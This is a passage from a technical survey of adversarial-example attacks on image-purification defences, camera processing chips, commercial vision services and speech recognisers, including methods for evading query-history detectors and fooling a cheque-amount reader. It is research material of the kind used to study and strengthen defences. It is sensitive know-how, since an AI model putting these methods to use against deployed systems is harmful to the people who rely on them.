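minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The first term keeps the change small. The second sums the classifier's loss ℓ after each reformer Rⱼ, where ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards the attacker's chosen wrong label. The third adds a penalty whenever a detector's score Dⱼ exceeds its threshold τⱼ. For a safety margin, the attackers set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, while the defender's rejected 0.1%. The resulting images made the real MagNet output a randomly chosen wrong label 99% of the time on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10.

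The defence did raise the average ℓ2 distance the attacker needed, from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Some of that increase probably comes from the attacker having to fool unseen autoencoders, and Carlini and Wagner did not try to tune the attack.

They also broke APE-GAN, a similar cleaning network, by running an ordinary gradient attack through it. The network amplified the perturbation it was supposed to erase. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 after, and faint lines from the attack came out darker.

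### Searching a generative model for a clean image

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two of the defences from the 2018 conference, replace the single pass through an autoencoder with a search. Each uses a generative model, a network that has learned the distribution of ordinary images, to find a likely image close to the input.

PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The defence replaces each pixel in turn with the most probable value within ε of the value received. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and dismissed an attack through the whole procedure because the gradient would vanish over so many steps and take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid computing that gradient, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

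Defense-GAN has a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image x, it searches for the z that brings G(z) closest to x, then gives G(z) to the classifier. The search runs gradient descent from several random starts. Each step replaces z with z − η∇‖G(z) − x‖², where η is the step size. The step's Jacobian with respect to z is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the squared distance. Over many steps, the product of these Jacobians can vanish or explode, as in a recurrent network.

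The Defense-GAN paper reports an attack on its own system with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack fooled the weakest version of the system 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. Without a limit on the perturbation, a working attack would have reached 100%.

Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop with a method they call reparameterization. Suppose the system computes f(g(x)), where g is the search. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the search leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. For any image of the form h(z), the system's output is then f(h(z)), and g has dropped out of the calculation. With Defense-GAN the obvious choice for h is the generator, because a picture that G produced is already its own closest match. The attack becomes

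minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is again low when the classifier is wrong. It starts from the z that best reproduces the original digit, and each gradient passes through G only once. On a normalised scale, the adversarial digits it found were 0.0027 from the originals on average, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. It found one every time.

These digits would defeat a Defense-GAN whose search always succeeded, but they did not defeat the real one because its search is imperfect. Given a picture that came straight from G, the search often ends at a slightly different picture, which the classifier may label correctly. This breaks the condition g(h(z)) = h(z), so the attack fails. Athalye and colleagues therefore turned to BPDA, which reduced accuracy to the 55% shown in the earlier table.

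They note that the defence has 0% accuracy in principle and that only its imperfections stop the ideal attack. This is a good reason not to expect a better generator or a longer search to help. But a defender would deploy the imperfect system, and 55% is only an upper limit on its robustness because the figure comes from one attack that used an approximate gradient.

### Masking without a non-differentiable part

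*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a pipeline without the long loops or rounding steps from which an attacker could tell that the gradient may be wrong. Its front end is DnCNN, a standard denoising network that is differentiable throughout. DnCNN has a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output so that the network needs to compute only a correction. Engineers normally add skip connections to help gradients pass through a network.

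Boytsov and colleagues put this network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier's weights and gave the front end a very brief round of adversarial training. It lasted at most one pass through the data, with a learning rate of around one millionth. These are the results for a small ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Classifier alone | With front end |
|---|---|---|
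| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps from 5 starts | 0% | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | not run | 75% |
| Square, a query attack | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with finite differences | 3% | 5% |
| BPDA | not run | 0% |

Standard PGD lowered accuracy by three percentage points, while attacks that did not use the gradient lowered it to nearly zero. The same method worked on three datasets and several kinds of classifier, including a vision transformer on ImageNet whose accuracy was 79% under PGD and 0% under BPDA.

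Unlike standard BPDA, their version takes the bare classifier's gradient at the original image x, without first passing x through the denoiser. This works because the denoiser hardly changes the image, so an image that fools the classifier alone also fools the whole pipeline.

It is less clear how such gentle training makes the gradient misleading. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults. One plausible cause is the training objective, which rewards the front end whenever PGD fails, whether because the image has become safe or because the gradient has become misleading. Producing a misleading gradient may be easier to learn than making the image safe.

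With added randomness, the query attacks also failed to expose the weakness. When the system chose at random among three such pipelines for each prediction, accuracy was 74% under Square and 64% under finite differences, but still only 3% under BPDA. Another test used classifiers that had some adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, that group kept 90.8% accuracy, well above the best networks on the public leaderboard, but adversarial examples made for the classifiers alone reduced it to 18.2%.

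### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned one into a cleaning stage called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the incoming image x:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

Here n is random noise with a spread of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. With α = 0.9, each pixel keeps about 95% of its value and gains noise with a spread of about 0.32, several times larger than the attacker's change. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

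Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as the noise increases. But the noise also erases the image's content, so the defender has to stop early. For CIFAR-10 they went a tenth of the way to pure noise, which takes about 100 denoising steps to undo. Their method, DiffPure, kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and 89.02% on clean images. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, without extra training data, kept 65.24% under the same attack. DiffPure also doesn't require retraining the classifier or assume a particular kind of attack.

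Testing this claim is hard because the exact gradient runs back through every denoising step, and standard software stores the intermediate results of all of them at once. Lee and Kim (2023) note in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that researchers had treated BPDA as the strongest available attack on most earlier purification defences, since it avoids this calculation. BPDA is a poor choice here, because Nie and colleagues' own results show 81.40% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, compared with 70.64% under the attack that used full gradients. BPDA treats the denoiser as the identity function when computing gradients, so it misses the complicated ways the denoiser's output depends on its input.

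Nie and colleagues computed the full gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation alongside the first and doesn't need to store the intermediate steps. The gradients are accurate only if the numerical errors stay small.

Their comparison of denoising methods shows how much the result depended on randomness. A deterministic version of the same process was slightly more accurate on clean images, at 90.79%, but its accuracy under attack was only 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using an attacker who knows the random draws in advance. It argues that these systems rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions and cannot remove the perturbation itself.

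*DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with a short diffusion process, which adds less noise, were vulnerable, partly because a short process makes the gradient easier to compute. So when a longer process scores better, some of the gain may come from a weaker attack.

### Errors in the gradients

The usual way to fit the exact gradient into memory is checkpointing. The software stores only the partly cleaned image after each step, then recomputes each step when the backward pass reaches it. The resulting gradient should be identical to the one from the full calculation. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examined the existing implementations and found mistakes in all of them.

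One was a rounding error in the variable that tracks time across the denoising steps. A widely used software library converts this variable into its own number format, but the checkpointing code kept using ordinary numbers. The two values drifted slightly apart, so the backward pass recomputed each step at slightly the wrong time. The drift accumulated, and in a test on one CIFAR-10 image, the error in the gradient grew as large as the gradient itself over the 100 steps DiffPure uses.

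Other mistakes affected particular systems. GDMP, a related purifier, compares the partly cleaned image with the original input at each step, so the input affects the final answer through extra routes. Earlier code left those routes out of the gradient, and on a test image the error was more than 10,000 times the size of the true gradient. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an attack that concentrates on the purifications most likely to fail. According to Kassis and colleagues, its code ran the denoiser forwards in fine steps and backwards in coarse ones, so it applied gradients to the wrong images. Most tests also averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 random draws, although the estimate kept improving up to about 64.

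Kassis and colleagues corrected these faults and repeated the attacks. They also changed the measure of success. Earlier evaluations usually purified the finished adversarial example once and recorded whether the classifier labeled it correctly. But an attacker who can resubmit the same image gets a new random draw each time, a risk Wang and colleagues had already pointed out. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The tests used different samples of a few hundred images, and the classifiers were not all the same size, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

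| Gradient | How the test counts a correct answer | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method (Nie and colleagues) | One purification | 70.64% |
| Best earlier result that Kassis and colleagues cite | One purification | 62.11% |
| Corrected | One purification | 48.05% |
| BPDA | Majority of ten purifications | 72.27% |
| Corrected | Majority of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Corrected | All ten purifications right | 17.19% |

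The drop from 62.11% to 48.05% is the clearest measure of the gradient errors, and the corrected attack used only 10 steps, while earlier attacks used up to 100. *ADBM* (2024) supports the lower figure with a separate implementation, in which DiffPure scored 45.83% under PGD with full gradients and many random draws.

The 17.19% counts an image as correct only if the system classifies it correctly on all ten draws. If the system gets an image right on 84% of draws, it will get it right ten times in a row only about 17% of the time. That matters for a spam filter, where the sender can keep trying, and less for a login system that locks after a few attempts. The majority vote removes the attacker's advantage from repeated attempts, and its 39.45% is probably the fairest single figure for comparison with a deterministic classifier. It is far below the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks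 that DiffPure had seemed to beat.

Faulty gradient code had been the main obstacle to attacking the purifier, and once it was corrected, the attacks designed specially to get round the purifier lost their advantage. Under the majority vote, DiffHammer's method left accuracy at 38.28%, which differs from plain AutoAttack's result by three images out of 256. On GDMP it did worse than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy at 25.39% compared with 16.80%.

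The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software discards by default. The published evaluation unintentionally omitted them and reported 92.67% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored them and, with 128 purifications per image, measured 25.78% accuracy by majority vote and 2.73% if all 128 had to be classified correctly.

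Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the collapse. The DiffPure paper had argued that the denoiser pulls any input back towards ordinary images. The theorem shows that an attack through the whole pipeline changes the distribution of images the denoiser produces, so the denoiser becomes the target. The reasoning is sound and matches what happened to APE-GAN. But it does not quantify how far an attacker can shift that distribution within a given ε, so the case against DiffPure depends on the measurements.

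### Smooth perturbations and shared weaknesses

Even under a majority vote, DiffPure's randomness gave some protection against attacks that change each pixel separately, because the added noise masks many of those changes. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. It replaces ε with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, so individual pixels can change more as long as the picture looks unchanged. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, by majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 0% on ImageNet. Adversarial training of the classifier did not help. These results undermine the idea that purification protects against attacks of any kind, which had been one of its main attractions, but they don't refute a claim about ε = 8/255 or the proofs that some denoisers carry for small ℓ2 changes.

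*TARO* repeats the smooth attack on a newer version of DiffPure and also gets 0.0%. It reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust, even against examples made for that version of DiffPure. However, its attack averaged over 20 draws at each step, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10, so a stronger attack may lower the purifier's measured robustness.

Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a fast, three-step diffusion purifier and submits them unchanged to eight other cleaning stages, including a mean filter, JPEG compression, DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. The attacker uses no queries or gradients from the target. With ε at only 4/255, the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The same kind of transfer between adversarially trained classifiers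 succeeded 5.8% of the time.

To see why, the study added small random changes to images and recorded which pixels of the cleaned output still changed. Different purifiers left many of the same regions sensitive, mostly around the main object, and differed mainly in how many pixels they suppressed. This also suggests that an attacker should copy a purifier that leaves few sensitive pixels, because the attack then has to rely on regions that other purifiers also leave sensitive. Consistent with this, examples made on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones.

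The 80.4% is an average over weak filters as well as diffusion models. Every pipeline in the test also ended in the same ordinary classifier, and the attacker had full access to it. This was deliberate, to isolate the purifier's effect, but an outsider attacking a private system would usually have to guess the classifier too.

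## Camera processing and preprocessing the attacker cannot see

Researchers who attacked DiffPure had its code, so they could run the purifier and, after fixing the gradient software, differentiate it. Camera makers and online vision services rarely give attackers that much access. The hidden stages are often ordinary steps such as resizing and JPEG compression, but the attacker may not know which ones the system uses, or may know but have no access to them.

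### From light to label

A lens focuses light onto a sensor, which records one brightness value per pixel. Each pixel sits behind a coloured filter, so this RAW image lacks most of the colour information at every point. An image signal processor (ISP) fills in the missing colours, a step called demosaicing. The ISP also removes noise, sharpens the picture and adjusts its tones. Software then crops or resizes the picture to the classifier's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels.

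In cars and robots, the ISP is usually a dedicated chip. The ARM Mali C71, for example, processes up to 100 12-megapixel images per second using less than a watt. Such chips are proprietary and have no usable gradient. Some researchers had proposed using parts of their processing as a defence.

### A surrogate for the image processor

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, attacked the Mali C71 and Movidius Myriad 2 chips as black boxes. They could feed in a RAW image and record the output image, and they had full knowledge of the classifier, a ResNet-101.

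To get a gradient, they trained a surrogate of each chip, a neural network that takes the same RAW image and learns to match the chip's output. Its first layer does simple demosaicing, and a standard image-to-image network does the remaining processing.

The surrogate's images looked like the chip's, but attacks built on it often failed. In one test, the attacker tried to get a photograph of a snowbird classified as a Shetland, but the real pipeline still classified it as a snowbird. Unlike BPDA, this attack uses the surrogate in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, so it needs the surrogate to be accurate on attacked images, and the surrogate was trained on ordinary ones.

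Phan and colleagues fixed this by collecting better training data. For each image they wanted to attack, they ran PGD on the first surrogate several times, with random target classes and budgets. They passed the perturbed images through the real chip and fine-tuned the surrogate on the results. This "local" surrogate was accurate close to those images, in the directions an attack was likely to take. An attack using it made the real pipeline classify the snowbird as a Shetland with 89% confidence.

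They also tried to fool one camera and spare another that used the same classifier. Write f_A and f_B for the two pipelines with surrogates in place of the chips, t for the attacker's chosen class and δ for the perturbation. The attack minimises

L(f_A(x + δ), t) + L(f_B(x + δ), f_B(x))

The first term falls as camera A's output approaches t, and the second stays low while camera B's output remains the same as for the unaltered image. PGD worked best when it alternated steps between the two terms.

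Phan and colleagues photographed ImageNet images displayed on a monitor and added the perturbation to the RAW capture before it entered the chip. In this table, an attack succeeds if the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class, while the other chip counts as fooled if the classifier outputs any wrong class.

| Chip attacked | Ordinary attack: success | Other chip fooled | Camera-specific attack: success | Other chip fooled |
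|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 92.2% | 4.3% |
| Mali C71 | 94.4% | 34.3% | 93.8% | 4.8% |

Phan and colleagues also designed their camera-specific attacks on these chips not to fool two simple software ISPs, and the attacks never did. An adversarial example transfers if it works on one system and also fools another. Even the ordinary attacks transferred poorly between the hardware chips, so an attacker who tested an image on the wrong camera could easily but wrongly conclude that the target was robust. Each chip was easy to fool once the attacker had a surrogate of it.

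An attack can also target a specific lens. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues changed the picture on the monitor by up to 20 brightness levels and trained surrogate models of the whole path from screen to finished picture. They used two cameras with the same chip and classifier but different lenses. The attack succeeded 90.7% or 91.5% of the time on the targeted lens, depending on which lens was targeted, and about 5% of the time on the other. The attack patterns seem to exploit the levels of fine detail that each lens passes best.

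Camera processing can also make an attack more effective. When the pipeline ended in an adversarially trained classifier, the attack succeeded up to 58.2% of the time, compared with the 26.6% that the classifier's developers had reported. The ISP had amplified the perturbation beyond the budget they had tested. Their robustness claim remains valid, but it covers only perturbations measured at the classifier's input, not those measured in the scene in front of the camera.

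These attacks need a lot of access. The attacker must intercept the data between the sensor and the chip to perturb a RAW capture, and needs the chip's output before classification to train the surrogate. The monitor experiment is more realistic, though a fixed screen is an easier target than a road sign seen from a moving car.

### Estimating slopes from queries

An online service normally returns labels or scores, not the processed picture, so an attacker has no recordings from which to train a surrogate of the hidden stage. One option is to imitate the whole service, as Papernot and colleagues did with Amazon's and Google's. Another is a query attack, which treats everything between the upload and the answer as one function F and measures its slopes. If e_i is a change of 1 in the i-th input value and no change elsewhere, then

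∂F/∂x_i ≈ [ F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i) ] / 2h

for some small step h. These finite differences do not require any stage to be differentiable. In the two-coordinate rounding example, probing 0.08 either way gives slopes of 3.75 and −2.5. Both have the right sign, although the true gradient is zero.

Estimating a gradient this way takes many queries, two for every input value. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates that one gradient for a 299-by-299 colour image takes 536,406 queries. At 1,800 requests a minute, Google's limit for its vision service in 2019, a single step of the attack would take about five hours. The paper's own attack, also called ZOO, therefore updates a few pixels at a time, starts with coarse changes to the image and concentrates on the pixels that matter most. The paper reports that, on small images and a large ImageNet network, this attack works about as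 well as a strong white-box attack.

### Attacks that see only the label

ZOO needs scores. If the service returns only a label, a small probe usually changes nothing, and the measured slope is zero again. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack needs only the label. It starts from an image the system already gets wrong, such as random noise, and works back towards the original. At each step it tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the system still gets the image wrong, the attack tries a small move towards the original. It adjusts its step size so that the system still gets the image wrong after about half of the sideways moves.

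The perturbations that the Boundary Attack found on ImageNet networks were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks. However, it used 1.2 million forward passes per image, while the gradient attack DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

The Boundary Attack helps detect a masked gradient. Brendel and colleagues ran it on networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that pushes the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes. Distillation had cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The Boundary Attack still fooled the distilled networks, with changes about 8% larger on digits and 50% larger on CIFAR-10 than for ordinary networks. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar, but given the 50% increase, distillation may have provided some real protection on CIFAR-10.

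Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made label-only attacks much cheaper by learning from every query, including those the Boundary Attack would discard. Their attack first uses a binary search to reach a point on the decision boundary. It then tries B small random steps u₁, …, u_B, each of the same length, and records φ = +1 if the system's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average

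(1/B) · Σ φ_b · u_b

points roughly along the gradient, because steps that lead to wrong answers tend to lie on the same side. The attack moves in that direction, searches for the boundary again between its new position and the original image, and repeats.

This estimate gets worse as the number of input values, d, grows. Where the boundary is locally flat and the number of queries, B, is much smaller than d, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about √(2B/πd). With 100 queries, it is 0.28 for a 28-by-28 digit and 0.02 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph, close to the average of 0 for a random guess. Reaching 0.28 on the photograph would take about 19,200 queries per step.

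The measurements show the same pattern. The last three columns give the median ℓ2 distance between the original and adversarial images after the given number of queries.

| Images | Input values | Queries for one finite-difference gradient | After 1,000 | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 1,568 | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
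| ImageNet | 150,528 | 301,056 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

Distances can be compared only within a row. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, the distance fell by 11% on digits, 38% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on ImageNet, so the attack had nearly converged on the small images but was still improving quickly on the large ones. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found that it had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, and suspected that the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary were responsible.

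### Resizing and cropping

Label-only attacks stop close to the decision boundary, so the adversarial images they produce are fragile. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) found that mild smoothing, JPEG filtering or reduced colour depth returned most such images to their original class.

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, saw something similar with attacks that use scores. They altered photographs of cats until a network labelled them as dogs, then compressed them as JPEGs. Only 1.3% to 18.7% of the images survived, depending on the attack, where survival meant that confidence in the wrong label fell by less than 0.05. But they ran the attacks without compression. An attacker who queries the complete service gets answers that already reflect the compression, and can also push the image further past the decision boundary before stopping.

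In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) tested label-only attacks with the preprocessing in place throughout. The preprocessing still made these attacks much less effective. In the case they highlight, adding a preprocessor raised the average perturbation distance an attacker needed from 3.7 to 28.5.

The reason is clearest with a nearest-neighbour resize, which shrinks a 1,024-pixel-wide image to 224 by keeping about one pixel in 21 and discarding the rest. An attacker who doesn't know this spreads the perturbation over every pixel, making its ℓ2 length about 4.6 times (1,024/224) what the surviving pixels require. That factor accounts for the whole increase that Sitawarin and colleagues measured, from 3.6 to 16.5. Cropping has the same effect on a smaller scale, since changes to the cropped border never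 reach the classifier. In two pipelines, one with resizing and one with compression, the uninformed attack's distance stopped improving after about 10,000 queries and stayed above that of an informed attack.

An attacker who knows how the system resizes images can work around the resizing. The attacker first shrinks the image and runs an ordinary attack on the small version, which the system's own resizing leaves unchanged. The attacker then computes the smallest change to the full-sized image that makes it shrink to the adversarial one. For a linear resize with matrix M, this change can be computed without a search as M⁺(x′ₛ − xₛ), where xₛ and x′ₛ are the small original and small adversarial images and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M.

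Rounding and JPEG compression are harder to undo because their outputs take only certain values. For these, Sitawarin and colleagues applied the preprocessing to each random probe before submitting it, so that queries explored only changes that would survive. They then carried the estimated gradient back through a differentiable copy of the stage. These are their results for HopSkipJump without a target class:

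| Preprocessing | Distance, unaware attacker | Distance, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | (same) |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing protected the classifier only because the attacker did not know about them. JPEG compression made the pipeline easier to fool than the bare classifier. Bilinear resizing kept a little protection, with a distance of 6.0 compared with 3.6 for the bare classifier, and neural compression kept much more. It is hard to say whether the resistance left by neural compression is real, because the attack assumes that compressing an image twice gives the same result as compressing it once,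 which is not true of neural compression.

Chains of preprocessors also resisted informed attacks better than the results for single preprocessors suggest. When resizing, cropping and JPEG compression were combined, knowing the chain let an attacker reduce the distance for a targeted attack from 283.1 to 153.7, still far above the 19.1 needed against the bare classifier. So Sitawarin and colleagues' claim that informed attacks recover their full strength holds for some common preprocessors, but not for this combination.

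### Finding out what the preprocessing is

Sitawarin and colleagues also showed how to identify the hidden stage from labels alone. The attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but receive different labels. Both images are so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change to the classifier's input will probably flip one of the labels.

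Next, the attacker guesses a preprocessor, say a bilinear resize to 224 pixels, and alters both images in ways that this resize would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before, so neither label can change. If it is wrong, some of the alteration probably reaches the classifier and flips a label. The attacker repeats the test with new alterations until the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If a label has flipped, the attacker moves on to the next guess.

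On models hosted by Hugging Face, identifying a centre crop took about 52 queries and a JPEG quality setting about 70. An arbitrary resize took 632 on average, because there were hundreds of sizes to check, but only about 49 if the attacker tried just the sizes that engineers commonly use. The attacker makes these queries only once per system, and they are few compared with the thousands that a label-only attack needs for each image. However, the method can find only preprocessors on the attacker's list.

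It also relies on the system giving the same answer to the same image every time, as label-only attacks generally do. *Closing the Gap* (2023) notes that random resizing and cropping therefore hamper such attacks badly. Random resizing can still hinder an attacker who sees only labels, even though it fails completely against a white-box attack.

Resizing can also add a weakness, because it discards so many pixels that an attacker can hide one picture inside a larger one and have it appear only after shrinking. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) built a label-only attack that exploits the resizing and the classifier together, and found that it defeated most defences against such hidden pictures.

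### A surrogate for the last model only

Some pipelines begin with a model that the attacker cannot copy or narrow down to a few candidates. *Keep on Swimming* (Collado and Stangl, 2024) studies a system that reads the amount on a cheque. The first model finds the handwritten amount and crops the image around it, and the second reads the digits. The attacker wants the system to read a different amount, and has a surrogate for the second model but not for the first.

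Running HopSkipJump on the whole system made it misread amounts, for example 100.00 for a cheque of 25.86, but the noise was too obvious for the attack to be useful.

Attacking the crop using the surrogate and then pasting it back into the cheque usually failed, because the altered digits caused the cropper to draw its box slightly differently and the perturbation no longer lined up. Collado and Stangl's method checks for this without needing a gradient through the cropper. After every few gradient steps, it pastes the crop back and runs the cropper on the full cheque. If the box has moved, the attack continues from the new crop, which still contains much of the earlier perturbation.

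| Attack on 20 cheques | Success | Time per cheque |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the altered crop back once | 5% | 50 s |
| Average gradients over 10 random crops (EOT) | 25% | 375 s |
| Check the crop and continue | 80% | 85 s |

EOT did poorly here because the cropper moves its box in response to the perturbation, not at random. Averaging over random boxes therefore optimizes the attack for many crops that never occur.

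The 80% success rate is only 16 of 20 cheques, but the gap between the methods is large enough to be convincing. A real attacker would probably succeed less often, because the surrogate was the attacked reader's own image encoder. The method also works only if the attacker can see where the first model cropped and can put the altered region back.

### Deployed vision services

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack succeeded against the company Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognisers, but most of the perturbations were at least a hundred times larger in ℓ2 distance than on their own ImageNet networks. Hidden preprocessing may partly explain the difference.

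Recent attacks use far fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacked image-labelling services from Google, Imagga, Tencent and Baidu using labels alone. Their successful attacks typically took 10 to 20 queries, while the best earlier method took tens or hundreds. They begin with a pattern based on the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail, which requires no queries. They then flip the sign of whole groups of pixels and keep the flips that bring the boundary closer. Depending on the settings, a 224-by-224 photograph has about 6,000 to 20,000 such groups instead of 150,528 separate values. The attack doesn't need an accurate gradient, since getting the signs right for the most important fifth to third of the pixels is often enough.

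With changes of up to 13 brightness levels, this attack fooled an ordinary ImageNet network on 55% of images within 50 queries and 97.5% within 1,000. Liu and colleagues report only 21% for HopSkipJump after 5,000 queries, which looks too low. In Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's own tests of HopSkipJump on the same type of network, half the images needed changes of no more than about 4 levels after 5,000 queries. The new attack is fast, but its lead over HopSkipJump is probably smaller than Liu and colleagues' figures suggest.

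Two other attacks on commercial services are harder to judge. *DP-TRAE* (2025) starts with a perturbation made on a surrogate and refines it with queries. It fooled Baidu's object recogniser on 92% of 50 images, often before it had used all its queries, which suggests that the surrogate perturbation accounts for much of its success. *GreedyPixel* (2025) changed fewer than 50 pixels per image, with no limit on the size of each change, using up to 400 queries to Google's and Amazon's services. The services' confidence in the correct class fell, sometimes to zero, but lower confidence does not always mean a wrong answer.

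All of these attacks require the service to answer a series of very similar images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposed that services keep a history of queries and look for such a series, and described ways for attackers to disguise one. Blacklight, a later detector, compares fingerprints of recent images. Liu and colleagues added random noise to their queries so that the fingerprints no longer matched, and Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

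## Speech recognition with recurrent networks

A classic speech recogniser runs audio through hand-written signal processing, then a recurrent network, then a search that picks the words. Each stage could obstruct a gradient attack, and early attackers found these systems difficult to fool. Houdini, a 2017 attack, could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded similar to the original speech.

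### From sound wave to words

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. DeepSpeech takes a waveform of 16,000 numbers per second of sound, cuts it into 50 short frames per second and measures the frequencies in each frame. For every frame, a recurrent network outputs a probability for each letter, for a space and for a "blank", which means no new letter. A search then turns these probabilities into text.

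Almost every stage has a usable slope:

| Stage | What it does | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Window | Multiplies each sample by a fixed number | That number |
| Fourier transform | Adds up samples with fixed weights | The weights |
| Squared magnitude | Computes a² + b² for each frequency | 2a and 2b |
| Mel filter | Groups frequencies roughly as the ear does | The filter's weights |
| Logarithm | Computes log m | 1/m |
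| Cosine transform | Adds up values with fixed weights | The weights |
| Recurrent network | Gives letter probabilities for each frame | Computable by unrolling |
| Beam search | Picks the most likely text | Zero or undefined |

The logarithm makes it hard to choose a step size because its slope is very steep at frequencies with hardly any energy. A step that suits a loud frequency can badly overshoot at a quiet one. Carlini and Wagner found that a single large gradient step could garble a transcript but could not produce a chosen phrase, which they attributed to the nonlinearity of the features and the network. They could produce the chosen phrase by taking many small steps.

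### Backpropagation through time

A recurrent network keeps a state h and updates it at every frame. In the simplest version, with single numbers for the input x and the output y,

hₜ = φ(w·hₜ₋₁ + v·xₜ + b),  yₜ = u·hₜ + c

Here φ is a squashing function and w, v, u, b and c are fixed weights. The chain rule doesn't apply directly to the loop this creates, so backpropagation through time unrolls it into one copy of the network per frame. For ten seconds of speech, this produces a feedforward network with 500 copies in a row.

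The attacker works backwards from the last frame. If gₜ is the slope of the loss L with respect to hₜ, and φ′ₜ is the slope of φ at frame t, then

gₜ = u · ∂L/∂yₜ + w · φ′ₜ₊₁ · gₜ₊₁

∂L/∂xₜ = v · φ′ₜ · gₜ

The first term of gₜ is the state's effect on the current output, and the second is its effect on all later outputs. One backward pass gives the slope for every input. The factor w·φ′ repeats at each frame, so the gradient can vanish. DeepSpeech uses long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, which are designed to keep gradients usable during training, and this also helps an attacker.

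Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) showed in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* that the method works for attacks. They attacked an LSTM network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The gradient gave a direction in which to move each word's numerical code, but most codes correspond to no word, so the attack searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word closest to that direction. It fooled the network on all 2,000 training reviews by changing about 9 words in an average review of 71.

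The attack was tested on reviews the network had trained on, and it ignored grammar. It made the network classify one complaint as positive by replacing the opening "I" with "Excellent". The result still shows that recurrence did not block the gradient. The bigger obstacle was that replacement words had to come from a dictionary. Audio has no such restriction, because an attacker can change each sample of a waveform almost continuously.

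### Avoiding the search

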